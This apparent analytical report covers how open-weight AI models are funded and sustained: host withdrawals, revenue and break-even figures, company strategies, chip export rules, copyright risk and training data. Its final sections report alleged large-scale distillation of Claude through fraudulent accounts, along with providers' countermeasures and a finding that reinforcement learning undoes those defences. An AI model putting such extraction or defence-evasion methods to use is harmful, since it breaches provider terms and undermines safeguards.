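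Hosts withdraw open models too. Moonshot plans to retire all its K2 models from its own API by the end of December 2026, according to Kimi's *Model Pricing*, and one host stopped serving Kimi K2.6 on October 30, according to Doubleword's *Kimi K2.6*. Customers can keep using a withdrawn open model by moving to another host or by renting eight H100s to run it themselves. If every host drops an unpopular old model, only the second option remains, and anyone who never saved a copy needs a download site that still offers one.

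People can keep a model they have downloaded, but the next version may never come. This is a real possibility for the Chinese models that most people use, because China's government has not decided how to balance openness against control, as Webster (2026) explains in *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?*

### Whether open models make a country independent

Many governments responded to the June block by looking for models that the US government could not switch off. Stanford FSI's *AI Sovereignty, Diffusion, and Risk*, a memo based partly on a workshop held five days after the block began, describes a widespread fear that the United States holds a "kill switch". The obvious alternative is to run open models domestically, and most of the good ones are Chinese.

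CFG objects that a European country doing this "simply substitutes one dependency for another". Mensch adds that someone else decides which versions to release, what they can do and under what licence. The models may also reflect their makers' politics. When Mendès France tested GLM as hosted by Mistral, 64% of the answers in Chinese and 47% of those in English were propaganda or refusals. Moving a model to a European server does not change this. European models can have the same problem, as Mistral Medium's answers about Xinjiang show.

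Supporters reply that owning a copy is very different from renting access. A government can fine-tune an open model on local data under its own laws and run it on domestic hardware, as Hugging Face (2026) notes. Open models can also cost less. According to Huxiu, one of Mistral's customers halved its costs by switching to Qwen, GLM and Kimi on European servers. But the World Economic Forum article recommends that countries develop their own open-weight models, which partly supports the objection.

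Open weights protect governments from the threat that worries them most, which is suddenly losing access to a model. Washington could stop the use of Fable overnight. Beijing can stop future releases of GLM, but a ministry that already runs it would still have a working model and would fall behind gradually, with months or years to find a replacement. That time gives a country much more of what Stanford FSI calls "AI agency", the ability to carry out its own choices. How much more depends on whether a "good enough" model can meet the country's needs. Last year's model would probably be enough for a tax office, but not for a cyber-defence agency facing attackers who use this year's.

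The country also needs hardware to run the model. Europe has only 5% to 6% of the world's AI computing power, according to CFG, and *Getting control where we can* (Gerut, 2026) reports that most of the chips in its "sovereign" projects come from the United States. A European ministry running a Chinese model on American chips depends on both countries for its next upgrade, though neither can easily switch off what it already has. CFG's objection applies fully to a ministry that only rents the model from a foreign host, because it has neither the weights nor the hardware.

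## Paying for models whose weights are free

A host can sell an open model cheaply partly because someone else paid to train it. Nagle and Yue (2025), in *The Latent Role of Open Models in the AI Economy*, counted 16 hosts selling access to DeepSeek's V3, while only OpenAI and its partner Microsoft sold access to GPT-5. DeepSeek paid to train V3, and any of the V3 hosts could undercut DeepSeek's price.

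Matt Garman, the head of Amazon's cloud business, told analysts in 2025, "If I spent billions to build it, I wouldn't give it away." RedMonk's *How to Think About Open Weight Models* quotes the remark as a fair summary of the problem. A year later, Amazon evidently had a reason to give away Ergo. Whether open development continues depends on how many companies, governments and donors have a reason to give models away or fund those who do, and how long those reasons last.

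### How much open models earn

People often say that open models account for 20% of tokens but only 4% of revenue. The Open Source Initiative's *The AI Era Arcs Toward Openness* repeated both figures in August 2026, taking them from Mozilla and giving no date for them. They come from Nagle and Yue's study of traffic on OpenRouter from May to September 2025, which found averages of 20.67% of tokens and 4.18% of revenue.

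Nagle and Yue could not see what customers paid, so they multiplied each model's tokens by its lowest listed price. OpenRouter handled just under 1% of the market, and it attracts customers who like to switch between models, so open models probably had a smaller share elsewhere. The 4% is also what customers paid to run open models on any host, so the companies that trained the models received only part of it.

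The earlier figures are now badly out of date. OpenRouter's *State of AI 2026* (2026) reports that open-weight models handled 78% of tokens on OpenRouter in the week of November 23, 2026, up from 31% a year earlier, though closed models still took nearly three quarters of the spending. On Vercel's gateway, open models' share of spending rose from under 4% in June to almost 9% in July, according to Vercel's *DeepSeek overtakes Google on volume, cost per token falls*.

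Open models earn a much larger share of the money than they did in 2025, but they earn less per token than closed models. Nagle and Yue found that open models cost about a sixth as much per token. OpenRouter's November figures imply a ratio between an eighth and a tenth.

### A break-even example

Suppose a developer spends $200 million on a model and earns 50 cents per million tokens after paying for the chips and electricity that serve them. (These numbers are invented.) It has to serve 400 trillion tokens to get its money back. If rival hosts take three quarters of the traffic, people have to use 1,600 trillion tokens in total before the developer breaks even. In general:

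total use needed = cost of the programme ÷ (earnings per token × developer's share of the traffic)

OpenRouter handled 250 trillion tokens in the last full week of November, so 1,600 trillion is a little over six weeks of the platform's total traffic. Fifty cents is a generous assumption, because most tokens on OpenRouter now come from agents, which repeatedly send the same text to the model, and hosts charge much less for text they have already processed. In early November, agent use cost an average of 12 cents per million tokens. If a developer keeps a quarter of that, as Zhipu does on its API, it earns 3 cents per million.

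| Earned per million tokens | Developer's share of traffic | Tokens the developer must serve | Total use needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| 50 cents | All | 400 trillion | 400 trillion |
| 50 cents | A quarter | 400 trillion | 1,600 trillion |
| 3 cents | A quarter | 6,700 trillion | 27,000 trillion |

The figure in the last row equals about two years of OpenRouter's entire traffic. The whole market is far larger than OpenRouter. *How big is the open model economy today?* (Lambert, 2026) reports that the host Fireworks alone serves over 40 trillion tokens a day to customers' customised models. But a developer has less than two years to earn money from each version of a model, because new versions take customers from old ones. Zhipu released new versions of GLM in February, June and August 2026.

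### Why companies publish anyway

Jamison and Yu (2026), in *Competing for the Future of AI*, tried to measure what companies gain from openness. They collected data on 95 open models that Meta, Mistral, DeepSeek, Alibaba and OpenAI offered between July 2023 and October 2025. They measured adoption by counting how many developers built on each model on Hugging Face every month. Each model's openness score was the average of its scores of 0, 0.5 or 1 on six features, such as its licence and what its owner disclosed about the data.

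Their economic model has two stages. The owner decides how open to make a model, and then outside developers choose which model to build on. A company that wants the most profit will keep making its model more open until the next step costs as much as it brings in:

cost of a little more openness = short-term benefit + long-term benefit

The cost here is what the company loses when rivals copy or resell its work, excluding the training bill. The short-term benefit is the value of extra users. The long-term benefit comes from what those users produce, such as fine-tuning methods and bug reports, which the company can use to improve its next model.

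Jamison and Yu estimate that the short-term benefits cover less than half of the cost, so the companies must have been counting on later benefits. Only Alibaba had a clear short-term gain. For Meta, DeepSeek and Mistral, the researchers could not distinguish the gain from zero.

They also found that openness attracts fewer extra developers as models get better. On their quality scale from 0 to 1, the effect disappears at about 0.43, and the best model in the data scored 0.575. They suggest that most developers cannot run the strongest models themselves, so the weights are less useful to them. If that is right, model developers benefit least from publishing the models that cost the most to train.

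The "less than half" figure is much less certain than it sounds. Jamison and Yu had no data on what openness costs a company, so they inferred the cost from how open the companies chose to be. This required assuming a short-term value for each adopter, which they set at 2.5. In the next step, they estimated that same value at 0.03. When they fed the new estimate back in and repeated the calculation, the results did not converge.

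The method also assumes that companies choose the most profitable level of openness. If a company published its weights out of principle, or because it misjudged the market, the calculation would still produce a large expected payoff. The evidence that outside work improves the next model comes from only 62 pairs of successive models and is statistically weak. The data include no closed models, so the study cannot compare open and closed strategies directly.

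The broader conclusion is still plausible, because most of the companies that publish strong models have some other business that benefits.

### Selling chips and cloud services

Nvidia has the most straightforward motive, since anyone who runs an open model needs chips and Nvidia sells most of them. In March 2026 it announced plans to spend $26 billion over five years on open-weight AI, according to Lü (2026), in *25家巨头高举开源大旗，OpenAI与Anthropic为何沉默？*. The money covers computing, research staff and support for outside developers as well as Nvidia's own Nemotron models. Nvidia also has a defensive motive, because if a few closed laboratories bought most of the world's chips, they could design their own and reduce Nvidia's profits.

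Lambert's *The inevitable need for an open model consortium*, published in Interconnects, gives three reasons why Nvidia might stop releasing open models. Nemotron could become good enough to annoy the closed developers that are Nvidia's biggest customers. Those customers could switch to their own chips anyway, leaving Nvidia without the spare cash to fund open models. Or Nvidia could do so well that it decided to keep its best model for itself.

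The resignation of Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, in November 2026 created a fourth risk. Huang had publicly championed open models, and Lambert (2026), in *Interconnects*, called his resignation a major setback for American open models. Nvidia still has the same financial interest in open models, but a new chief executive could easily decide that $5.2 billion a year is too much to spend on them.

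Cloud companies earn money when customers run models on their servers. RedMonk thinks this is partly why Alibaba and Google have been so active in developing models, and the same reasoning probably explains Amazon's Ergo. Amazon does not appear to have published what Ergo cost. But it can also earn hosting revenue from Chinese models such as Kimi or GLM without paying to train anything. It has a reason to keep training open models only if customers want an American one, or if it worries that the supply of Chinese ones will end.

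### Meta's changes of course

Meta has no cloud business and pays for its models out of advertising revenue. It has published them mainly to weaken its competitors. If good models are free, closed developers cannot charge as much for theirs, and Meta depends less on buying from them. Economists call this commoditising a complement, which means that a company makes the things its product relies on as cheap as possible.

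Meta developed the Llama models on this reasoning for two years. Llama 4 did badly in 2025. Critics alleged that benchmark answers had leaked into its training data, and Meta never released the weights of Behemoth, the largest version. In June 2025 Meta spent $14.3 billion on a 49% stake in the data company Scale AI, made Scale's co-founder Alexandr Wang its chief AI officer and began hiring researchers on pay packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars, according to *Life After Llama*.

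The first result was Muse Spark, a closed model released in April 2026. Meta offered API access only to selected partners, so Fortune (2026) considered the model even more proprietary than the paid models of Meta's rivals. Meta said it hoped to open later versions, but developers who had built their projects on Llama had little other indication that it would.

In August, Meta changed direction again. It announced Muse Glimmer, a family of small open models for laptops, and promised to publish the weights of Muse Spark 1.2. In an essay published the same day, Mark Zuckerberg argued that a few companies should not control powerful AI and that America needed open models to compete with China's, according to Fortune's *Meta brandishes open source AI models again* (2026).

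In October, Meta finally published the weights of a large model, Muse Spark Open, which has 816 billion parameters. Three days earlier, it had released Muse Wonder, a closed model that competes with the best from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google. Patience (2026) points out in *Patience on AI* that Meta makes no money directly from either model.

Meta now keeps its best model private and publishes a weaker one, so it has not gone back to its Llama policy. The weaker model still puts pressure on competitors' prices but does not give them Meta's best work. The arrangement could last for years, since advertising brings in far more than a training run costs. It could also end quickly, because the decision belongs to one executive who has changed course twice in a year. If Meta starts selling Muse Wonder to businesses, Muse Spark Open will compete with it.

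### Zhipu and the business of selling tokens

Zhipu has no advertising or chip business, so it has to earn its money from its models. Its finances are public because it listed its shares in Hong Kong in January 2026. In 2025 it lost almost $500 million on revenue of 724 million yuan, about $107 million.

These are its results for the first half of 2026, in millions of yuan, mostly from Li (2026), in *云端商业化提速，智谱上半年营收同比增近400%*:

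| | First half of 2025 | First half of 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Revenue | 191 | 954 |
| Revenue from the API and open platform | 29 | 825 |
| Cost of sales | 95 | 702 |
| Gross profit | 95 | 252 |
| Research and development | 1,595 | 2,131 |
| Adjusted net loss | 1,750 | 1,964 |

Installing models on customers' own computers made up 85% of Zhipu's revenue in early 2025 and 14% a year later. The company now mainly sells tokens, especially to programmers, who use a lot of them. But Zhipu has to pay for computing every time one of these customers uses the model, and its overall gross margin fell from 50% to 26%.

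The API business's margin rose from slightly below zero to 24.6%. Zhipu doubled its average API price and cut the cost of producing each token by about 80%, according to Yicai Global's *Z.AI Rises After Chinese Firm Narrows First-Half Loss* (2026). Any competent host can offer most of the same models, but customers evidently do not all go to the cheapest one.

Research costs are the problem for Zhipu. Huxiu calculates in *营收涨4倍、亏损20亿，智谱还没证明自己* (2026) that the company's gross profit rose by about 160 million yuan while its research spending rose by about 540 million. The headline net loss shrank by 12% only because it includes items such as changes in the book value of financial instruments; without them, the loss grew.

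Zhipu's more recent sales look much better. It reported annualised API revenue of $1.6 billion at the end of August, which is August's revenue of about $133 million multiplied by twelve. August brought in nearly as much as the whole first half. At a margin of 24.6%, August's revenue gives a gross profit of about $33 million, against research spending of about $52 million a month in the first half. Zhipu would cover its research at annualised revenue of roughly $2.5 billion if it could hold research spending steady, but it almost certainly can't, because its competitors keep spending more.

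Investors are covering the shortfall. In July, Zhipu sold new shares for about HK$31.4 billion ($4 billion), enough to cover about seven years of losses at the first-half rate. So far, Zhipu has not had the funding trouble that Interconnects predicted for Chinese open-weight developers.

Raising the next $4 billion may be harder. Zhipu's shares rose from HK$116 at their listing to a peak of HK$2,980 in June, then fell to HK$1,195 by the end of August. Investors who paid HK$1,588 in July had lost a quarter of their money within two months. They accept the company's losses because they expect enormous profits later. If they came to believe that rival hosts would take those profits, they could stop funding Zhipu well before it ran out of cash.

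### Other developers that depend on customers and investors

MiniMax, which is also publicly traded, lost about $250 million in 2025 on revenue of $79 million. Moonshot is private and discloses much less about its finances. In July, days after it launched Kimi K3, demand exceeded its computing power and it stopped accepting new subscriptions. A closed developer's customers would have had to wait for access, but once Moonshot had published the weights, customers it could not serve could use the model through other hosts.

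Mistral sells companies its models and helps install and adapt them, and many of its customers want a European supplier. It also hosts Chinese models, which makes commercial sense but shows how a company could stop training large models and still keep its open-model business. If customers are as happy with a Chinese model such as GLM on a Mistral server as with Mistral Large, Mistral will find it hard to justify its training budget.

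### Governments and charities

China's government supports open-weight developers as a way to make the country the world leader in AI by 2030. RedMonk names an $8 billion National AI Industry Investment Fund as one source of this support, and lists Alibaba, DeepSeek, Moonshot and Zhipu among the companies that benefit. The support could continue after private investors lose patience, but it could also end for political reasons, for example if Beijing decided it was giving too much away to foreign competitors.

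Governments elsewhere mostly pay for models that companies have little reason to build. A Swiss public consortium trained a national model on public supercomputers and released the weights, data and code. Governments are attracted to models that work in their own languages and that researchers can inspect in full. Funding depends on politicians continuing to think such a model is worth the money, even though free foreign models are often more capable.

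Charitable funders pay for similar reasons. Scientists who study the inner workings of language models are among the heaviest users of the Olmo models from Ai2, a non-profit. Such research has large public benefits and few paying customers, which makes it a good use of charitable money.

Charitable budgets are small, though. Current AI, a non-profit that wants to build a public alternative to the big companies' models, has commitments of $400 million from France, Google DeepMind, Salesforce and others (Stanciuc, 2026, *Current AI is building a public alternative to Big Tech AI*). Nvidia's planned spending averages slightly more than that every month. Lambert thinks the cost of training has already begun to push non-profits out of frontier-scale work. Several well-known people left Ai2 and Alibaba's Qwen team in early 2026, including Ai2's chief executive. Grants will probably continue to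 support small and medium-sized fully open models, but will not pay for a competitor to Kimi.

### A consortium of users

Lambert proposes that companies that rely on open models pay for them together through a consortium. Each member would contribute a tenth of the cost of training a near-frontier model, or a fiftieth if enough companies joined. For a $1 billion model, that would be $100 million or $20 million each. In return, members would have some influence over what the consortium built, such as the sizes of the models, and would get early access so they could prepare their products.

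Lambert calls this the only stable long-term way to pay for open models near the frontier. He expects companies to see the need for it as training costs rise into the billions and individual developers stop publishing their best work. The case would be even stronger if closed laboratories stopped selling access to their strongest models.

Free-riding is an obvious problem, because a company that pays nothing can download the finished model on the same day as everyone else. Members are therefore buying influence and a head start, which are worth something to a large host or software company, but perhaps not $100 million. The consortium could sell non-members a commercial licence, but that would make the model less open.

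Lambert also admits that his instinct is that a consortium would fail, because training a good model takes a focused team with a clear goal. A bank, a car maker and a cloud company would want different models, and a committee might produce one that suited none of them. Members could also leave whenever a Chinese developer released a better model for free. This is probably the main reason no large consortium exists yet, since companies rarely pay for what they are still getting free.

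Two partial versions of this exist. Nvidia has organised a Nemotron Coalition of AI laboratories but provides most of the money, so the coalition has the same weaknesses as Nemotron itself. The AI Alliance, a group of organisations that supports open-source AI, has set up an association that can raise funds for Project Tapestry, in which members share computing resources and build models suited to different cultures.

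### Signs that the money is running out

Financial accounts like Zhipu's are rare, so outsiders usually have to judge a developer's finances from how it releases its models. It would be worrying if a developer took longer to release its weights, tightened its licence, or kept its best model closed.

A developer that delays publishing a model's weights faces no competition from other hosts in the meantime. RedMonk finds that Chinese developers typically publish weights 10 to 14 days after announcing a model, while American ones often take over 100 days, if they publish at all. Meta released the weights of early Llama models on the day it announced them, but took 96 days with Llama 3.1. Moonshot took 12 days with Kimi K3.1 Pro, so it shows no sign of trouble by this measure. If its next two large models each took two months, the delays would be hard to explain except by a need for revenue.

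Licences have already become stricter. Muse Spark Open has the same $20 million revenue threshold for hosts as Kimi K3, and MiniMax M3 has a similar one, as Lambert notes. Alibaba released the 27-billion-parameter version of Qwen 3.8 under a standard open-source licence, but put commercial restrictions on the 2.4-trillion-parameter version.

These terms are a sign of financial pressure, but they could also relieve it. If rival hosts in the invented example paid the developer 10 cents per million tokens, it would break even at 1,000 trillion tokens of total use instead of 1,600 trillion. Most users would lose nothing, because their revenue is far below the threshold. A modest fee from large hosts may be the most practical way to keep independent developers publishing, if courts enforce it and the hosts don't switch to a model without one.

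Keeping the best model closed and publishing an older or smaller one, as Meta now does, is a more serious change. Lambert expects this to become normal, with more companies publishing small models and fewer publishing large ones near the frontier. Developers may do this even when they have enough money. Zhipu raised $4 billion in July and its API sales are growing quickly, so if it keeps its next large GLM model closed, it will more likely be because the model has become too valuable to share with rival hosts.

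## Obtaining chips, training data and outputs from stronger models

A developer with money can still lack the computing power it needs. Lv and Zhang report in *Chinese AI Startups MiniMax, DeepSeek, Moonshot Face Distillation Accusations* that in February 2026, a month after listing its shares, Zhipu called for help with a shortage. Chinese laboratories make most of the leading open models, and the US government decides which American chips they can buy. Open developers also need text that other people own, and many train on answers from closed models whose owners object to this.

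### What Chinese developers can buy

Nvidia needs a US licence to sell its advanced chips to China. Under the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026), the government decides case by case whether to allow sales of chips up to the H200, a version of the H100 with more memory. The Bureau, which runs export controls for the Commerce Department, normally refuses licences for stronger chips, including the B200 and B300.

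An exporter must show that the sale will not delay American customers' orders. Total shipments of a chip to China also cannot exceed half of what its maker has shipped for use in the United States. That limit will probably stop growing as American buyers move to newer chips.

A Chinese company cannot avoid these limits by having the chips delivered to a foreign subsidiary. According to the law firm Greenberg Traurig, the Bureau restated in May 2026 that exports to a company with a Chinese parent need a licence wherever that company is. Renting was easier because, on the usual reading of the rules, a Malaysian data centre with a non-Chinese owner could buy Nvidia chips and let a Chinese laboratory train on them over the internet.

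### The November rule on renting chips

The US government restricted such rentals on November 19, 2026. According to Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), anyone supplying advanced chips needs a licence if they know the chips will go to a data centre that gives Chinese-owned companies "significant" computing power. The rule applies worldwide and also covers companies from other countries under a US arms embargo.

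The threshold is 12 million units of "total processing performance". A chip's total processing performance is the number of operations it can do per second, in trillions, multiplied by the number of bits in each operation. An H200 can do about 1,979 trillion 8-bit operations per second, which gives it about 15,800 units, so roughly 760 H200s reach the threshold.

According to DeepSeek's technical report on V3, the final training run took 2.8 million chip-hours on H800s, which do arithmetic at about the same speed as the H200. With 760 such chips, the run would take five months. Without a licence, a Chinese developer could therefore still rent enough computing power to repeat the training of a leading model from 2024. A model the size of Kimi K3 probably needs many times more. Splitting the work between sites does not help much, because the rule counts data centres together if they are linked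 to work as one.

Data centres that already serve Chinese companies above the threshold have 90 days, until February 17, 2027, to get a licence. The rule also requires licences for shipping advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, unless the buyer is American.

Smuggling is part of the reason for this second measure. US authorities suspect Megaspeed, a Singapore company that rents computing power in Southeast Asia to Chinese customers, of diverting Nvidia chips to China. Jensen Huang resigned as Nvidia's chief executive after scrutiny of his ties to a former head of Megaspeed, according to ABC News' *Trump administration moves to block China from indirect access* (2026). President Trump suggested that the Commerce Secretary might have delayed action against Megaspeed to avoid a "blow up" with Beijing. Chinese developers' access to chips therefore depends on diplomacy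 as well as law and could improve or worsen quickly.

If the rule works, its effects should appear from spring 2027. Chinese laboratories would take longer to release large models, or turn away customers to save chips for training. Moonshot stopped taking new subscriptions in July 2026, before the rule existed, so a single laboratory turning away customers would be weak evidence that the rule is working.

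### How far Huawei can replace Nvidia

The US government cannot easily stop Chinese developers from buying Huawei's Ascend chips. These chips are already useful for serving models but are harder to use for training. A host can answer a request with one server or a small group, and if a chip fails, it sends the request elsewhere. In a training run, which can last weeks, thousands of chips each process part of the data and then combine their results before starting the next step, so one slow or faulty chip can hold up all the others. Developers also have to adapt training software that they have built and tested over years for Nvidia's chips.

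In June, Feng (2026) reported in *Huawei chips refine DeepSeek model in leap for China's AI self-reliance* that Chinese chipmakers were succeeding at inference but struggling with training. That month, the Shenzhen government announced that a Huawei-led team had post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model on 1,000 Ascend 910C chips, according to James (2026), in *Huawei-led team claims it post-trained DeepSeek's 1.6-trillion-parameter model*. This was an advance because the team adjusted all of the model's weights. But the team started from a model that was already pre-trained, and pre-training usually takes far more chips.

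Other Chinese laboratories are moving earlier stages of training to domestic chips, and *Can Chinese silicon replace Nvidia?* (Shen, 2026) lists five models trained on them. The clearest test will be DeepSeek V5, as DeepSeek plans to use Huawei's Ascend 950 as its main training chip in 2027, according to *DeepSeek V5 reportedly targets Huawei Ascend 950 training in 2027* (Li, 2026). DeepSeek is also reportedly helping to shape Huawei's later designs. Huawei's next chip, the Ascend 960, is due in 2027 too, though the company still trails Nvidia's best, as The Straits Times (2026) reported in *Huawei set to unveil China’s best answer to Nvidia AI chip reign*.

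Huawei's Ascend chips help Chinese developers even before they match Nvidia's at training, because each one used to serve customers can free an Nvidia chip for training. If DeepSeek's V5 arrives on time and about as close to the best closed models as V4 Pro was, the United States will have lost much of its control over Chinese open models. A long delay, or a return to Nvidia for the main training run, would suggest that the United States still has much of that control.

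### Public supercomputers

Universities and public projects can apply for time on government-funded supercomputers. The Swiss national model, Apertus, was trained on Alps, a supercomputer in Lugano with about 10,750 Nvidia GH200 chips. The project's 2025 technical report, *Apertus*, says the team used 4,096 of them for its 70-billion-parameter model and estimates that such a run takes about 90 days.

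That is 8.8 million hours of chip time. Renting it would cost about $19 million at the $2.20 an hour that Spheron charges for an H100, which is similar to the processor in a GH200. Few universities could pay that, but a government that owns the machine can grant that time to a single project.

Training took about a sixth as much computation as Llama 3.1 405B, which was then more than a year old. Even so, it occupied over a third of Alps for three months, and climate scientists and physicists also want to use that machine. A public supercomputer can therefore support an occasional medium-sized model, but not a developer that releases a large one every few months. The teams also need chips to run the model for users after training, and public supercomputers rarely have the staff or spare capacity to serve millions of people.

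Governments control this supply, so a budget cut or a change of research priorities could end it. It also depends on Nvidia, which made the chips in Alps and in Britain's largest public AI machine, Isambard-AI. Longer gaps between releases from projects like Apertus would be an early sign of trouble.

### Why publishing training data invites lawsuits

Language models learn mostly from text that other people wrote, and much of it is under copyright. Someone who wants to sue a developer has to show that it copied their work. That is difficult if the developer keeps its data secret and much easier if anyone can search the dataset.

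Meta's 2023 paper on the first LLaMA named Books3, a collection of nearly 200,000 pirated books, as a source of training data. Authors including Richard Kadrey and Sarah Silverman cited this disclosure when they sued Meta that July. Meta's paper on Llama 2, published the same month, described the training data only as a new mix from publicly available sources, without naming them.

A developer that publishes its training data takes on a second legal risk. Training copies text within the company, while putting the dataset online distributes copies to the public. Copyright law treats these as separate acts, so a court could allow the training but forbid publishing the dataset. Paying for the text may not help, since a licence to train on a newspaper's archive will rarely include permission to give the archive away.

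In the United States, developers rely on fair use, which permits some copying without the owner's consent. Two federal judges in California ruled in June 2025 on whether it covers AI training. In *Bartz v. Anthropic*, the judge found that training on books was fair use but that building a permanent library of pirated copies was not. Anthropic later agreed to pay $1.5 billion to settle the piracy claims. In *Kadrey v. Meta*, the judge ruled for Meta because the authors had offered too little evidence of harm to their sales, but warned that training without permission would often be illegal. Appeals courts have not yet settled the question for generative AI.

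A developer that keeps its training data secret is harder to sue, but once a case begins it has to answer the same questions as an open developer. Anthropic had not published its data, and the *Bartz* lawsuit forced it to disclose that it had downloaded more than seven million pirated books.

Publishing only the weights may also carry some legal risk. In November 2025, a Munich court ruled that OpenAI's models contained copies of memorised song lyrics. A week earlier, the High Court in London had found that an image model's weights were not an infringing copy of the photographs used to train it. If other courts followed the Munich ruling, a developer that published weights containing memorised lyrics might also be distributing the lyrics. An open-weight developer can't filter the model's answers once people have the file, as a closed developer can.

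### Openly licensed datasets

Some researchers avoid the problem by using only text that is out of copyright or that its owners have licensed for reuse. For *The Common Pile v0.1*, Kandpal, Lester and colleagues (2025) collected eight terabytes of such text from 30 sources, including government documents, old books and program code. They used it to train two 7-billion-parameter models, one on 1 trillion tokens and the other on 2 trillion. The models did about as well as the Llama 1 and Llama 2 models of the same size, which took similar amounts of computing to train.

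This suggests that legally safer text isn't much worse than ordinary web text, token for token. But Llama 2 dates from 2023, and there isn't enough open text to train a much stronger model. *Common Corpus* (Langlais and colleagues, 2025), another large collection, holds about 2 trillion tokens, while Alibaba trained Qwen3 on 36 trillion. Open licences can also be wrong, for example when someone uploads another person's article and marks it as free to use.

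| Data | Tokens | Legal approach |
|---|---|---|
| Common Corpus | About 2 trillion | Only public-domain and openly licensed text |
| Olmo 3's main training mix | About 6 trillion | Mostly ordinary web text, published in full |
| Apertus | 15 trillion | Web text, leaving out sites that had opted out |
| Qwen3 | 36 trillion | Not published |

Developers of the strongest fully open models therefore accept some legal risk. The Apertus team reduced it by leaving out text from websites whose owners had asked AI companies not to collect it, even when the team had copies from before the request. This follows European law, which generally allows automated copying for data analysis unless the owner has opted out.

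A single appeals ruling that training on copyrighted text is unlawful would hurt every developer, but closed developers could buy licences and keep training. Fully open developers would probably have to rely on a few trillion tokens of open text. Early warning signs would be developers withdrawing published datasets or describing their data more vaguely in each new paper.

### How distillation works

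By training a student model to imitate a teacher, a developer can make up for some of the data and computing power it lacks. If the question is x and the teacher's answer is a series of tokens y₁, y₂ and so on, training adjusts the student's weights to reduce

L = −Σ log p(yₜ | x, y₁, …, yₜ₋₁)

where p is the probability the student gives to the teacher's next token. The sum falls as the student becomes more likely to write what the teacher wrote. A teacher can also grade the student's answers or invent practice tasks for it.

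Training on a stronger model's outputs saves time because the student model does not have to discover a good method by itself. Suppose, for illustration, that a model solves a type of problem once in 10,000 attempts. A developer who rewards correct answers will usually get no successes from 1,000 attempts, so the model has nothing to learn from. If training on a few thousand worked solutions raises the success rate to one in ten, the next 1,000 attempts will produce about 100 successes, and ordinary reinforcement learning can continue the training from there.

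DeepSeek's 2025 paper *DeepSeek-R1* compares two ways of training a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. A copy trained by reinforcement learning alone scored 47% on AIME 2024, a school mathematics competition. Another copy, fine-tuned on about 800,000 examples, most of them reasoning from R1, scored 72.6%.

For training a student model, a stronger model's reasoning is more useful than its final answers. Anthropic trained a student on the full reasoning of Claude Opus 4.8, and it scored 80.4% on the programming test SWE-bench Verified, according to 许 (2026), in *Anthropic公布反蒸馏进展*. When trained on summaries of the reasoning, the student scored 71.8%. Closed developers therefore try hardest to protect the reasoning.

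### The accusations and the replies

Distillation is a normal technique that closed laboratories use to make small versions of their own models, but they object when a competitor distills their models without permission. In a memo to Congress on February 12, 2026, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of trying to "free-ride" on American laboratories, TechInformed reports. Eleven days later, in *Detecting and preventing distillation attacks* (2026), Anthropic accused three Chinese companies of using about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect answers from Claude. By September, Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) attributed further campaigns to seven Chinese laboratories.

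| Accused developer | Month of accusation | Exchanges with Claude |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek | February 2026 | Over 150,000 |
| Moonshot | February 2026 | Over 3.4 million |
| MiniMax | February 2026 | Over 13 million |
| Alibaba | September 2026 | Over 151 million, from May to July |

Anthropic also reports that DeepSeek, Xiaomi and Moonshot sent their own users' conversations to Claude and trained on its replies. Some of the conversations contained names, email addresses and company data. If this is right, customers with sensitive data have a good reason to run Chinese models themselves or use an independent host.

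DeepSeek, Moonshot and MiniMax did not immediately respond to Reuters in February (Babu, *3 Chinese AI Firms Distilled Claude with 16 Million Interactions Says Anthropic*). In July, after American officials accused Moonshot of distilling US models to build Kimi K3, a spokesperson for China's Ministry of Commerce called the charges baseless and said that many American companies distil Chinese models (*Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*, 2026).

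American developers do build on Chinese models, but that does not answer the first point. Most of those models' licences allow it, while Anthropic forbids distillation of this kind and does not sell Claude in China.

Anthropic used internet addresses, account records and information from other firms to match the traffic to companies. Outsiders cannot check most of this evidence, and Anthropic competes with the companies it accuses and has long supported export controls. Still, OpenAI and Google have reported similar attempts on their models, and neither the ministry nor the companies have offered another explanation for the traffic. Large-scale distillation very likely took place.

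### Anthropic's countermeasures

Anthropic's *Strengthening our defenses against distillation attacks* (October 2026) reported that new measures had cut the data distillers could collect by around 90% to 99%. The company now restricts access to Claude's reasoning, uses automated filters to catch attempts to extract it, and makes repeated attempts more expensive. It has also banned tens of thousands of accounts. OpenAI has taken similar steps. *OpenAI cuts reasoning trace leaks to block model distillation* (O'Shei, 2026) reports that in OpenAI's own tests, one kind of attack succeeded 54% of the time against GPT-6 Astra and 0.2% of the time against GPT-6.2 Astra.

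These measures have drawbacks. Distillers are paying customers, so Anthropic gave up what it calls meaningful revenue from trillions of tokens. Some honest developers have had to change their software. O’Shei objects that people who run AI agents need to see the reasoning, since it often shows the first sign that an agent is going wrong.

The measures may also achieve less than the percentages suggest. If Anthropic cut a campaign of 151 million exchanges by 99%, 1.5 million would remain, nearly twice the number of examples DeepSeek used to train R1's student models. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (Javaheri, Panfilov and colleagues, 2026) found that a student can make up for lower-quality data if its developer continues with reinforcement learning. Such students improved as much as those trained on a teacher's full hidden reasoning.

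### Whether open models depend on copying

Anthropic claims that the Chinese laboratories' progress depends "in significant part" on what they took from American models. The size of the campaigns supports this, since companies would be unlikely to pay for 151 million exchanges that did not help them. MiniMax redirected nearly half its traffic to a new Claude model within 24 hours of its release, which suggests that it valued training on the newest model. Anthropic's experiments also produced large gains from fewer exchanges than the laboratories collected.

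But a student needs to be a strong model already before it can learn much from a teacher's long programming sessions, and distillation does not supply the pre-training, the model's design or the engineering that makes it cheap to run. DeepSeek has also shown that it can develop reasoning without copying it directly. It trained R1-Zero, an early version of R1, by reinforcement learning alone, and the model's AIME score rose from 15.6% to 71%. (Its underlying model had read web pages that contained answers from OpenAI's models, so it may have learned something from them indirectly.)

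The number of exchanges is also a poor measure of how much a company gained. DeepSeek had the fewest exchanges of the four companies in Anthropic's figures, but it was the first to match OpenAI's reasoning models. Its 150,000 exchanges amounted to less than a fifth of the number of examples it later used to train small models.

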